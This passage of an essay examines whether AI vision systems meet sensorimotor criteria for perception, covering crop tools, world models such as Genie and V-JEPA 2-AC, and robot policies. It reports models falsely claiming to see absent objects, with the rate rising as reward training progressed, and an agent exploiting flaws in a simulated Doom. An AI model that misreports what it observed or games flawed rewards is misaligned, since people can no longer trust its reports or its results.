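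### Cropping and rotating while reasoning

Vision-language models with a crop tool work in nearly the same way, except that they write out their reasoning between glimpses. OpenAI popularised the method in 2025 with its o3 model, under the name "thinking with images". *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a typical tool. The model writes a request that gives the number of an image and the corners of a box, with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000. A program converts the coordinates to pixels, cuts out the box and returns it as the next image. The original is image 0 and the crops take later numbers, so the model can also crop a crop.

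Some systems have more tools. In an example from *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a model brightens a picture, raises its contrast, crops it, rotates it by 90° and sharpens it to answer one question. Developers often teach these skills by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer.

Cropping can help models a great deal. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions about crowded scenes such as bookcases and street views. In 99% of them, the crucial detail fills no more than a hundredth of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16% correctly from a single view and 56% when it could crop. The majority answer of three people was correct 63% of the time. GPT-5.4 cropped more than Gemini but did worse, answering 31% correctly with about 11 crops per question, while Gemini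 made fewer than four. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

### Crops that make no difference

To find out whether the crops mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced each one with a black rectangle of the same size. Gemini's score fell from 56% to 12%, so most of its correct answers had depended on the crops. On V\*, an older benchmark of small details, the nine models they tested still scored between 76% and 87% with black crops, compared with 92% to 97% with real ones. A high score on V\* is therefore poor evidence that a model uses what it zooms in on.

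Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, returned crops from random places in the same picture instead. On V\*, the results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, with an answer forced at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

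Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 often requested crops until they reached the limit of 12 without answering, which explains part of their losses. DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with real ones.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a single crop changed a model's preference for the right answer, defined as the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one. For DeepEyes, this preference rose by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a crop of somewhere else, so most of the increase came from requesting a crop, regardless of what it showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.20 and 0.001.

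Models can also misreport what a crop contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced each model's first crop with one that either contained the object in question or did not. DeepEyes reported seeing the object in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV reported not seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that contained it, even though its developers had rewarded it for cropping the right region. *CodeV* (2025) counts tool use as faithful if any of the crops contains the target, but cropping the right region helps little if the model misreads the crop.

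Zhao and colleagues then repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model during it. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of reporting absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. The researchers suspect that once a model can answer a question from the whole picture, a reward for correct answers no longer favours reading the crop.

They therefore trained their own model on questions for which a correct crop still helped. They kept a question only if acc(I, V) − acc(I) was above a threshold, where acc(I) is the model's current accuracy with the whole picture I, and acc(I, V) is its accuracy when it also has the correct crop V. For 94.5% of crops, the resulting model correctly judged whether the object was present. It scored 90.1% on V\*, compared with 78.5% for the model they started from. These results support their explanation, but this isn't a clean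 test because they also wrote new questions and added a reward for answering without the tool when possible.

DeepEyes resembles O'Regan and Noë's broken missile. Its training also suggests that zooming is often only a means to an end, since practice with crops made the model better at answering from a single view. According to Wang and colleagues, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement from such training to changes in the model's own abilities and less to mastery of the tool.

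### The law of a crop tool

A crop tool obeys a simple law. Let I(a, b) be the colour stored at point (a, b) of a picture. If a crop has its top left corner at (x, y) and magnifies by a factor s, the colour at point (u, v) of the crop is

C(u, v) = I(x + u/s, y + v/s).

If the model moves the box right by δ pixels, everything in the crop slides left by sδ pixels, where s is the magnification. At a magnification of 4, a move of 10 pixels shifts the contents by 40. This holds for every picture, just as the scene slides across the retina whenever the eye turns. The relation is therefore very like an apparatus-related contingency. A program could also use a steerable window of this kind to discover the law of the straight line from a single picture.

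A crop can also give the model detail that was in the original file but lost in the version it first received. Suppose a picture is 4,000 pixels wide and a program shrinks it to 1,000 before the model receives it. A sign 40 pixels wide is then only 10 pixels wide and probably illegible, but a crop from the original restores all 40. Enlarging the sign further adds no detail, whereas a person who walked up to the real sign might see the brush strokes.

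Enlarging a crop also differs from stepping closer because it enlarges near and far things equally. If someone walks half a metre towards a cup that is 1 metre away, the cup's image doubles in size, while the image of a window 10 metres away grows by only about 5%. A crop tool would double both. This difference in how near and far things change is called *parallax*. It doesn't distinguish cropping from an ordinary glance, though, because an eye turning in a motionless head also produces almost no parallax.

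| | Crop from a file | Turn of the eye | Step to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and far things shift differently | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Fresh light arrives from the scene | No | Yes | Yes |
| The scene may have changed since the last look | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden side can come into view | No | No | Yes |
| Part of a body moves | No | Yes | Yes |

A model can still select the wrong area. In another example from *Thinking with Programming Vision*, the model works out roughly where the text is but gives slightly wrong coordinates, and the tool returns the area next to the text. The tool follows the request exactly, so the error lies in how the model converts a location in the image into coordinates.

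O'Regan and Noë's first condition for vision requires exploration governed by both kinds of contingency. A crop tool provides something like the apparatus-related kind and a few laws of flat shapes such as lines, but not the laws by which a coin narrows to an ellipse or a jug's handle comes into view.

### The picture as an outside memory

The best case for counting a zooming model as an explorer comes from O'Regan and Noë's idea of the world as an outside memory. Someone at the office can recall her kitchen whenever she likes, even though she isn't thinking about it now. They think seeing works similarly, except that the details are stored in the world. A viewer has few details of a scene at any moment, but she can get any of them by quickly shifting her eyes or attention, so she has the impression of seeing everything at once. They compare this to a refrigerator light, which seems to be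 always on because it is on whenever anyone checks.

A model that zooms uses the picture file in much this way. In *VisualNeedle*, it starts with an overview in which the answer is usually illegible, and zooms in on a detail when the question requires it. Gemini's performance collapsed when the crops were black, which shows that it was relying on the file for these details. It didn't need a complete internal copy of the scene, and O'Regan and Noë argue that people don't need one either.

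One reply is that the file is finite and the photographer chose the place, the moment and the lens. If a van was blocking the shop sign, no crop will reveal it. This is a good reason to deny that the model explores the street, but a weaker reason to deny that it explores anything. A historian who searches an old street photograph with a magnifying glass is limited in the same way, and she surely sees the photograph and much of what it shows.

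A more important difference is that nothing alerts a zooming model when the image file changes. O'Regan and Noë say that sudden changes in a scene draw attention automatically, so a viewer in effect monitors all of it. With ordinary memory, "no whistle will blow" if a person forgets a Latin noun overnight. Similarly, if another program erased the shop sign from the file between two crops, the model could detect the change only if it happened to crop that area again. In this respect, the file is more like ordinary memory than like a scene in view. Because the file lacks "grabbiness", the capacity to draw attention automatically, a zooming model could have a modest kind of mastery and still lack part of what they think gives seeing its feel.

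### What a mirrored tool would show

One way to test for mastery is to change how the tool's output depends on the model's request. O'Regan and Noë point out that people notice something odd when they look into a fish tank, because moving the head produces unusual distortions. An experimenter could similarly mirror a zooming model's coordinates without telling it, so that a request for the strip between x₁ and x₂ would return the strip between 1000 − x₂ and 1000 − x₁.

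Suppose a sign lies between 100 and 200. The model requests that strip but receives the one from 800 to 900, which shows a parked car. It can locate the car in its overview, but this one result could come from either a mirrored tool or one that shifts every request by 700. If the model then requests 300 to 400, a mirrored tool returns 600 to 700, while a shifted tool would run off the edge of the picture. Two requests can be enough to distinguish the two rules, and a model that had adapted to the mirrored tool would request 800 to 900 to get the sign. The experimenter should also include a condition with random crops, in which a model can detect that something is wrong but has no new rule to learn.

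Wang and colleagues' experiment supplies that second condition. DeepEyes mostly behaved as usual. In one example, when the crop didn't show the target, Mini-o3 wrote "it seems I missed it" and tried another box. Its average number of requests rose from 2.1 to 9.1. Attributing the failure to a misplaced box was reasonable at first, since models do misplace them, but much less so after several failures.

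Qwen3-VL-8B did better when the fault was obvious, scoring 61.8% with black crops and 30.4% with random ones. In one example, it apologised for a technical problem and answered from the original picture. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar pattern in language agents using other tools. The agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault. A mirrored crop tool would produce faults of the plausible kind.

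Noticing a fault is also easier than adapting to it. In one *ToolVision* (2026) case, the model cropped a keyboard instead of a screen three times in a row. It recognised the mistake from the images alone and switched to a tool that finds objects from a description. This solved the problem by avoiding coordinates, so a test of adaptation should offer no such alternative. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues changed the working environment of agents that operate a computer by typed commands. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to diagnose its cause and revise their strategy. An older experiment, *Tools Fail* (2024), was more encouraging, since language models with a silently broken calculator could learn to doubt it when the prompt gave them suitable help.

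The closest result on learning a new law comes from *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a model has to move and rotate a matchstick without knowing the scale of its commands. GPT-5, a 2025 model, did better when it could consult more of its earlier moves and their results, as one would expect if it was working out the scale. But the models often repeated a rotation of the same size instead of adjusting it. In four other tasks, all four models tested did worse on average without written feedback on their moves, so they seem to have been poor at judging the effects of their actions from the pictures alone.

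None of these experiments gives a model a crop tool that follows a new law the model could learn. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that mirroring only the codes inside the network that mark each patch's position was enough to flip a model's answers about left and right. This suggests that the models get left and right from these codes. With a mirrored crop tool, the codes would conflict with the results of the model's own requests.

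A model might pass the test by explicit reasoning, writing that the tool is mirrored and subtracting each coordinate from 1000. That would be propositional knowledge, whereas O'Regan and Noë require practical knowledge. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could secretly restore the normal tool and give the model a new picture. People who have adapted to prisms make errors in the opposite direction when they take them off. A similar error on the model's first request would not be enough to show practical knowledge, because a model following a written rule would make it too. Errors that continued after the model learned that the tool was back to normal would be stronger evidence.

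A model that fails to adapt to the altered tool may still have mastered the normal one, just as the spinning hoverfly had mastered normal flight. Failing to notice the change would be stronger evidence against mastery. If a model reports seeing the shop sign whatever the tool returns, it can hardly be using a grasp of how its requests change what it receives.

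## Interactive video generators and other action-conditioned world models

A one-line formula can describe how a crop tool changes an image. No comparable formula describes how the view changes when someone walks down a street, because the change depends on what is in the street. But a network can learn to predict the change from many examples of movements and the views that followed. Such a network is an action-conditioned world model, and it seems to have much of the knowledge that perception requires on the sensorimotor account.

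Let oₜ be the observation at time t, such as a video frame, and aₜ the action at that time. The model gives

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

which is the probability of each possible next observation, given all the observations and actions so far.

Suppose the current frame shows a jug whose handle is just out of sight behind its right edge. If the action is a small turn of the camera to the left, a good model gives a high probability to frames in which everything has shifted to the right. The same would happen with anything else in front of the camera, so this is an apparatus-related contingency. If the action is a step to the right around the jug, the handle starts to appear in the likely frames, which is an object-related contingency. Anyone can keep the past frames fixed, try different actions, and see how each would change the view. In this sense the model is a written-out set of sensorimotor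 contingencies. It differs from a video predictor, which doesn't take actions as input, and from a model that generates new views of a single object, which doesn't represent the passage of time.

### A street that a user steers

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can move through. As Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain in *Genie 3* (2025), the third version works roughly like this:

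1. The user describes a world in words, and the model generates an opening view.
2. The user gives a command to move or turn.
3. The model takes the description, the earlier frames and the user's commands, and generates the next frame. It does this 24 times a second.
4. The new frame joins the record that the model uses for later frames.

To keep a building in the same place, Genie 3 has to recover the building's position from earlier frames, because unlike some other methods it doesn't build an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene. One minute of play already produces 1,440 frames.

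The first Genie inferred its controls from video as latent actions. DeepMind said only that Genie 2's training used "a large-scale video dataset", according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024). Genie 2's worlds lasted up to 60 seconds, though most published examples ran for 10 to 20. Genie 3 extended this to a few minutes.

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still puts the limit at a few minutes of continuous interaction, but the new version adds sound and talking characters. Users steer with a keyboard and can also type instructions, such as a change in the weather. Between these inputs, Google's Gemini model "monitors and steers the scene", in DeepMind's words, quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026).

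Only the controls for moving and looking resemble sensorimotor contingencies. Typed instructions are less like movements than key presses are, because an instruction can specify what happens rather than what the user does. In one robotics experiment, Gemini wrote a step-by-step plan for a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene was running. If a caption says that the robot lifts a cup and the video then shows the robot lifting it, the video is poor evidence that any particular arm movement would have lifted the cup.

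### A predictor that steers a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a world model to choose a robot's movements. They froze the encoder of the video predictor V-JEPA 2, which had learned from about a million hours of ordinary video, and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm by remote control.

Each frame of the robot recordings comes with seven numbers that give the gripper's position, its orientation and how far open it is. Assran and colleagues defined an action as the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. P learned to predict E(oₜ₊₁), the code of the next frame, from the frames, arm positions and actions so far. Training reduced the absolute difference between the predicted code and the actual one. P gives a single predicted code instead of a probability for every possible frame. The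 recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for tasks or success.

Under this definition, an action is the movement the arm made, which may differ from the command it received. If the arm pushed against a heavy box and didn't move, the record would contain no action. So the model learned how the view changes with the arm's actual movement. This is more like what a person knows from feeling her arm move than like an efference copy.

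The finished system, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), controls an arm as follows:

1. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup.
2. The encoder turns this picture and the current camera image into codes.
3. A search program draws 800 possible movements at random, and P predicts the code that would follow each one.
4. The program keeps the movements whose predicted codes are closest to the goal's code and draws new ones similar to them. It does this for ten rounds.
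5. The arm makes the movement that the search has settled on, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

Each movement takes 16 seconds to choose and requires 8,000 predictions. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to copy demonstrated movements. Each figure comes from 20 attempts:

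| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The system succeeded more often at placing the cup than at the simpler task of grasping it, even though placing involves grasping, so the percentages are rough. People also helped it with placing by supplying three goal pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system moved from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps.

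Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to predict the results of the arm's movements. It took four minutes to choose each movement, even with a tenth as many candidates in each round. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, Cosmos never grasped the cup or placed either object. The smaller search may partly explain these failures, but a model evidently doesn't have to generate video to be useful for control. Meta has since reported a 20% improvement in grasping on real robots with V-JEPA 2.1.

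### Turning away and looking back

When a user looks away from a generated room and then turns back, the model has to produce the same furniture again, whereas a real room stays as it was.

Early systems often failed at this. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of the game Minecraft, generated each frame from the previous one, and a frame filled with sky contains no information about the landscape below. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, observed that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to produce a completely new world. According to heise online's *Genie 3*, Google's GameNGen, which imitates the game Doom, loses track of enemies within seconds after they go out of sight.

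Genie 2 could reconstruct some of what had left the view. In a demonstration of Genie 3, the trees beside a building stayed the same as they went in and out of view, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter say the model can draw on what it showed up to a minute earlier. TechRadar's *Google Genie 3 lets you create 3D worlds* describes a clip in which someone rolls blue paint onto a wall, turns away and turns back, and the stripes are still in place. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4* gives the newest version's limit as two minutes. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and whole objects can still drift, especially in long sessions, after several edits, or as the user moves around.

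Most of this evidence comes from the developer's own demonstrations, which show that the models can succeed but not how often they do. The demonstrations also favour things that should stay the same while the user looks away, such as a painted wall. A thorough test would also include things that should change. If a dog was trotting across the square when the user turned away, for example, the model would be wrong to show it in the same spot ten seconds later.

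O'Regan and Noë argue that a viewer doesn't need to remember the details of a scene because she can always look again. A user of Genie 4 can also rely on looking again, but only for a couple of minutes. If a shop sign in the generated scene has changed when she looks back, there is no original to correct it against.

### Unusual moves

V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions are reliable only for movements like those in its training recordings. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in them.

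Even a movement within this range can be inaccurate. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres along one axis, but the model's prediction matched the goal best at about 5 centimetres. The repeated camera images make such errors less harmful. If the arm always covered half the remaining distance, four movements would bring it from 10 centimetres away to about 6 millimetres. In the reaching tests, the gripper got closer with every movement and ended less than 4 centimetres from its target.

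The camera's position is a more serious problem. A command to move 10 centimetres along the robot's left-right axis shifts the gripper across the image if the camera is in front, but mostly towards or away from the camera if it is at the side. The robot's base is often out of view, so a single image may not show which way the axis points. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

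A person in this situation could wiggle the arm and watch which way it moved. People show the same ability to learn from the results of their movements when they adapt to prisms. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner starts each round of predictions from the current image and arm position, so it doesn't use the results of earlier movements to work out the axis. The system can correct an error in the gripper's position, but not an error in how it predicts its commands will move the arm.

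A simple test of an interactive generator is a sequence of moves that should return the user to her starting view. A turn to the left followed by an equal turn to the right should do this, and so should 36 turns of 10° in the same direction. If each of the 36 turns were off by half a degree in the same direction, she would end up facing 18° away from where she started. Each turn would look fine on its own, but she would see after the full sequence that the rules relating her turns to changes in the view were inconsistent.

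### Moves that should change nothing

Some actions should make no difference to parts of the scene. With s for the agent's own state and ξ for the exogenous state, Lee and colleagues write this as

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ).

The action a appears only in the part that concerns the agent's state. Testing a generator against this would take many runs from the same starting point with different actions. Clouds and distant traffic might behave differently from run to run, but the frequency of each behavior shouldn't depend on which way the user walks.

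A model that matched its training data perfectly could still fail such a test. For example, a developer might train a generator on film of the pedestrian crossing whose button does nothing, and the film might show each press but not who is waiting. Because the walk signal follows every press in the film, the generator would produce the signal whenever a user pressed the button.

Such a generator would have learned what tends to follow a press in the recordings, whereas a sensorimotor contingency concerns the effect of pressing. The formula at the start of the section doesn't distinguish the two, so the model is a written-out set of contingencies only if the recordings contain enough actions that don't depend on hidden features of the scene.

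A real model has failed in a similar way. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a Doom level in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, then let an agent practise in the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all or made a fireball vanish as it formed, though moving has neither effect in the original game.

### Which part would be the perceiver

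A defender of world models can say that they contain exactly the knowledge the theory requires. They encode how the view changes with movement, even in scenes absent from their training data, and in far more detail than anyone could put into words. A good world model can take a movement as input and produce the view that follows, whereas DINOv3's circle of views had no input for movement and VGGT could only estimate where a camera had been.

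The obvious objection is that only something that senses can exercise mastery. When someone explores a generated street, she acts and the model supplies what she sees, so the model serves as her environment. A flight simulator also computes how the runway will look after each movement of the stick, but nobody thinks the simulator sees the runway. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also treat Genie 3 as an environment. They let SIMA, DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds, pursue goals in Genie 3's scenes. "Like any other environment", Genie 3 received the agent's actions but not its goals.

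The defender might answer that an ordinary environment needs no knowledge, since a jug obeys the laws of perspective without computing them, whereas Genie 3 has had to learn them. But to be the perceiver, the model would have to know its own sensorimotor contingencies, and it has learned the user's. The generator receives key presses and produces frames, so its own contingencies would be regularities in how its frames affect the next key press, for example that users tend to turn round when a bear appears. The formula leaves these out, because it gives only the probability of frames given actions.

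Rafiee and Sutton add that sensorimotor contingencies depend on which movements a particular body can make and how its senses are arranged, and are not abstract mappings from inputs to outputs. The Genie models' demonstrations include views from a drone, a skier and the rider of a dragon, and the same command to turn would have different effects in each. The models have learned something about how the world looks from many moving bodies, none of which is their own.

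These objections leave open whether another system could use the model's knowledge to perceive. V-JEPA 2-AC is part of a system that might. A camera receives light from a real table, the predictor predicts the effects of different movements, and a robot arm makes one of them. If anything perceives, it is the whole system, just as it is a person who sees rather than her visual cortex alone. By the standard that O'Regan and Noë apply to their missile, the system has some mastery, because it uses what it has learned about movement to choose its next action.

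O'Regan and Noë hold that vision requires exploration governed by apparatus-related contingencies as well as object-related ones. The system falls short in one important respect, because its camera is fixed. It is like a person who keeps her head and eyes still and watches her hand. It has learned how the image changes when the arm moves, but none of its movements shifts the whole scene or brings the far side of a jug into view.

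The system also doesn't explore in the ordinary sense. Rafiee and Sutton describe perceivers as moving to find things out, for example by turning the head to clear up an ambiguity. V-JEPA 2-AC picks whichever movement should bring the image closest to the goal picture. If a box hid part of the cup, the system wouldn't push it aside for a better look unless doing so also made the scene more like the goal. A developer could mount the camera on the arm and reward the system for reducing uncertainty, so neither shortcoming seems inherent to world models.

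### Practice in a generated world

World models can also help agents learn. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents act for a while, train a world model on the recorded experience, practise on sequences that the model generates, and then act again. In 2022, a four-legged robot learned to walk this way in about an hour. When researchers began pushing it, it adapted within about ten minutes. The robot did much of its practice on generated sequences, but that hardly makes its mastery of walking unreal, because it kept correcting its model with data from moving on a real floor.

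Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent had no such correction, since it practised only in the imitation. In the version where the monsters were easiest to exploit, it survived an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the original game, it lasted an average of 193, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* raises the same worry, that agents trained in Genie 4 might become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation.

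On O'Regan and Noë's account, the Doom agent can still count as having some mastery, because mastery depends on where a system normally operates, and this agent was very well tuned to the imitation. The laws it had mastered were real regularities in how its input depended on its actions, though they differed from Doom's. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, so that the agent could no longer rely on the imitation's flaws, it survived for 918 steps there and 1,092 in the original game. Mastery gained in a generated world can therefore carry over to the extent that the two worlds follow the same laws.

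Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned a model of Minecraft from records of people playing and practised entirely inside that model. It then found diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of steps, though in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents did badly because their records contained too few examples of the actions they wrongly preferred. Practice inside a model lets an agent try such actions, but the model's predictions of their results are learned from the same kind of record. If no player ever dug in a certain way, practice can repeatedly confirm the agent's mistaken belief about what would happen.

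An agent could have real mastery and still see nothing in the generated world. Seeing a monster requires a monster, or at least something that determines what is there. The original Doom is also software, but its program stores the position of a monster behind the player's back, so a player who turns round can find out whether she was right about it. A frame-by-frame generator may not have a fixed position for the monster. If so, an agent that turns round doesn't discover where the monster was, because its turning leads the model to put the monster somewhere.

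## Vision-language models turned into robot policies

A robot can pick up a cup without a world model. A vision-language-action policy (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into commands, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the results of thousands of movements before it makes one. A VLA isn't passive in use. But developers train it mostly to copy people, and it is less clear that it learns how its own movements change its input.

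### From captions to commands

The conversion usually works like this:

1. Developers start with a trained vision-language model, such as Google's Gemma 3.
2. People steer robots by remote control, which engineers call *teleoperation*, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands.
3. The model receives the images from one moment in the record, together with a written instruction. Training makes the commands that the person gave next more probable.
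4. In use, the robot's own cameras supply the images, and the robot carries out the model's commands.

Let oₜ be the images and joint positions at time t, ℓ the instruction, and aₜ, …, aₜ₊H the commands that followed. The third step then maximises the average of

log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊H | oₜ, ℓ).

RT-2 (Google DeepMind, 2023) and OpenVLA (2024) produce robot commands as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. According to *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), OpenVLA's developers gave new meanings to tokens the language model rarely used. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, Hoffmann and Patni (2025) describe the coding for RT-X, which builds on RT-2. A command consists of seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, each assigned to one of 256 equal bins. For example, if the gripper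 can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, each bin covers about 0.04 centimetres, and a move of 2 centimetres to the right falls into bin 180.

Many newer policies have a separate action module. π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence, joins a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to an action module with 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The module turns random numbers into commands in five steps, much as a video generator turns noise into a clip. This lets it sample one path instead of averaging the demonstrations. If half the demonstrators passed a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path would go through the vase, but a sampled path goes round one side.

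Policies often issue commands in *chunks*. π0.7 produces 50 commands from one set of images, enough for one second on most of its robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk.

Collecting robot data by teleoperation is slow. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 338 hours of recordings just for taking Lego apart and 400 for folding towels. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi instead collected over 100,000 hours of data from people doing tasks with handheld grippers, then added about 10,000 hours, mostly from robots. With an average of less than ten hours of further data per task, the resulting policy succeeded 75% of the time on four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for an older policy from Physical Intelligence.

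Performance is still uneven. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google DeepMind's own figures for a policy released in July 2026. A two-armed robot picked up and placed objects correctly 74% of the time, and a humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a successor in November and called it DeepMind's most capable VLA.

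### What training on actions does to the visual features

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) notes that OpenVLA combines features from DINOv2 and SigLIP. Both encoders learned from still images. Evidence is mixed on whether training on actions improves these features, although one might expect it to do so if acting were important for perception.

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from, using scenes that contained a carrot and several boards with pictures on them. The original model had to say whether a named board was present and where it was, while OpenVLA had to put the carrot on it. Both scored 69% on colours, but OpenVLA scored 24% on public-information signs, compared with 62% for the original, and 40% on shapes, compared with 59%. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the ability to recognise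 colours survived because colour is useful for control and common in robot data. The comparison may exaggerate the visual loss, since a policy could recognise a sign and still fail to connect it with the right movement.

They also trained a simple probe to sort ordinary photographs into 100 categories from OpenVLA's features. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 79.9% to 77.5%, when OpenVLA received further training on one robot's tasks. When they also trained the policy to keep its features close to those of a fixed image encoder, the probe reached 82.1%, and the policy did better in 12 of 13 tests with altered objects, scenes or starting positions.

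But preventing any change to the visual encoder was much worse. With a frozen encoder, Kachaev and colleagues' policy succeeded in at most 5% of attempts on each of the 13 tests. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports a smaller drop. On one set of simulated tasks, freezing the encoder roughly halved the success rates of two policies and reduced a third policy's from 55% to 13%. *VLM4VLA* suggests this happens because the scenes robots work in differ from those the encoder was trained on, though a sensorimotor theorist could take it as evidence that features learned by looking at photographs are inadequate for acting.

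Action training can also make spatial information harder to extract. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compared a vision-language model with a matching VLA and found that depth became less decodable in the VLA's late layers. The policy may still use depth to work out how far to reach, but do so before its last layers, which have to produce commands.

Developers now try to protect what the vision-language model learned before robot training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) limits changes to the early layers and mixes image captions into the training. Ai and colleagues let π0.7's action module read the vision-language model's internal codes, but block the module's training signal from altering them. The vision-language model still learns to predict robot commands as tokens, so its codes adapt to action anyway.

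### A camera in a new place

A policy that had mastered how its movements change its input should cope when a camera moves, or at least be able to find out what has changed. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies on simulated tasks and altered one aspect of the scene at a time. The figures are percentages of successful attempts:

| Policy | Unaltered | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Layout changed | Arm starts in a new pose |
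|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 43.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 |

Several policies performed fairly well under changed lighting but badly when the camera was moved. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for a newer policy, which lost only 1.6 percentage points under changed lighting but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. Moving the camera changes the relation between commands and the image's geometry, while changing the lighting does not. A changed camera position also caused trouble for V-JEPA 2-AC.

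A camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. With only the wrist view, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Fei and colleagues moved only the outside camera, so the wrist camera's view kept its usual relation to the commands. This may explain the policies' success, rather than the fact that the wrist camera moves with the arm, as an eye moves with the head. For this reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blacks out the wrist camera in its own tests.

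Some policies seem to have memorised where things are. Adding distracting objects had little effect on the performance of five of the ten policies, but performance dropped significantly when the target was in a new place. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, policies still tended to go for the soup.

All these policies have publicly available weights, and larger commercial ones may do better. Training can also reduce the problem. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) attributes it to policies using flat images without information about the camera's position, which makes them fit the viewpoints in their data. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a policy that could work with a moving or hand-held camera after training on demonstrations from five camera positions. It still failed mainly when the target was at the edge of the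 picture, the arm blocked the view, or the movement was beyond the arm's reach. A robot that could turn its own camera might have avoided the first two kinds of failure by looking again.

*Cross-View Action Consistency* trains a policy to give the same commands for different views of the same scene. This invariance is useful because the movement needed to reach a cup, for example, doesn't depend on where the camera is. But the training doesn't teach the policy how the view would change if the camera moved.

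According to *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), developers typically freeze a VLA's weights before deploying it, so it can't learn from its failures the way people wearing prisms do. A policy that receives earlier images as well as current ones, as π0.7 can, might in principle adjust without changing its weights.

### The carried kitten and the steered robot

Hoffmann and Patni call the use of large models in robots "weakly embodied" AI. A body's shape and materials can simplify control, as when a walking leg swings forward mostly by its own weight. They argue that the usual vision-language-action model can't exploit this, because it outputs a position for the gripper and leaves control of the joints to other software. They also object that it typically has a single loop from sensors to motors, and that its three to ten commands a second are too few for real tasks.

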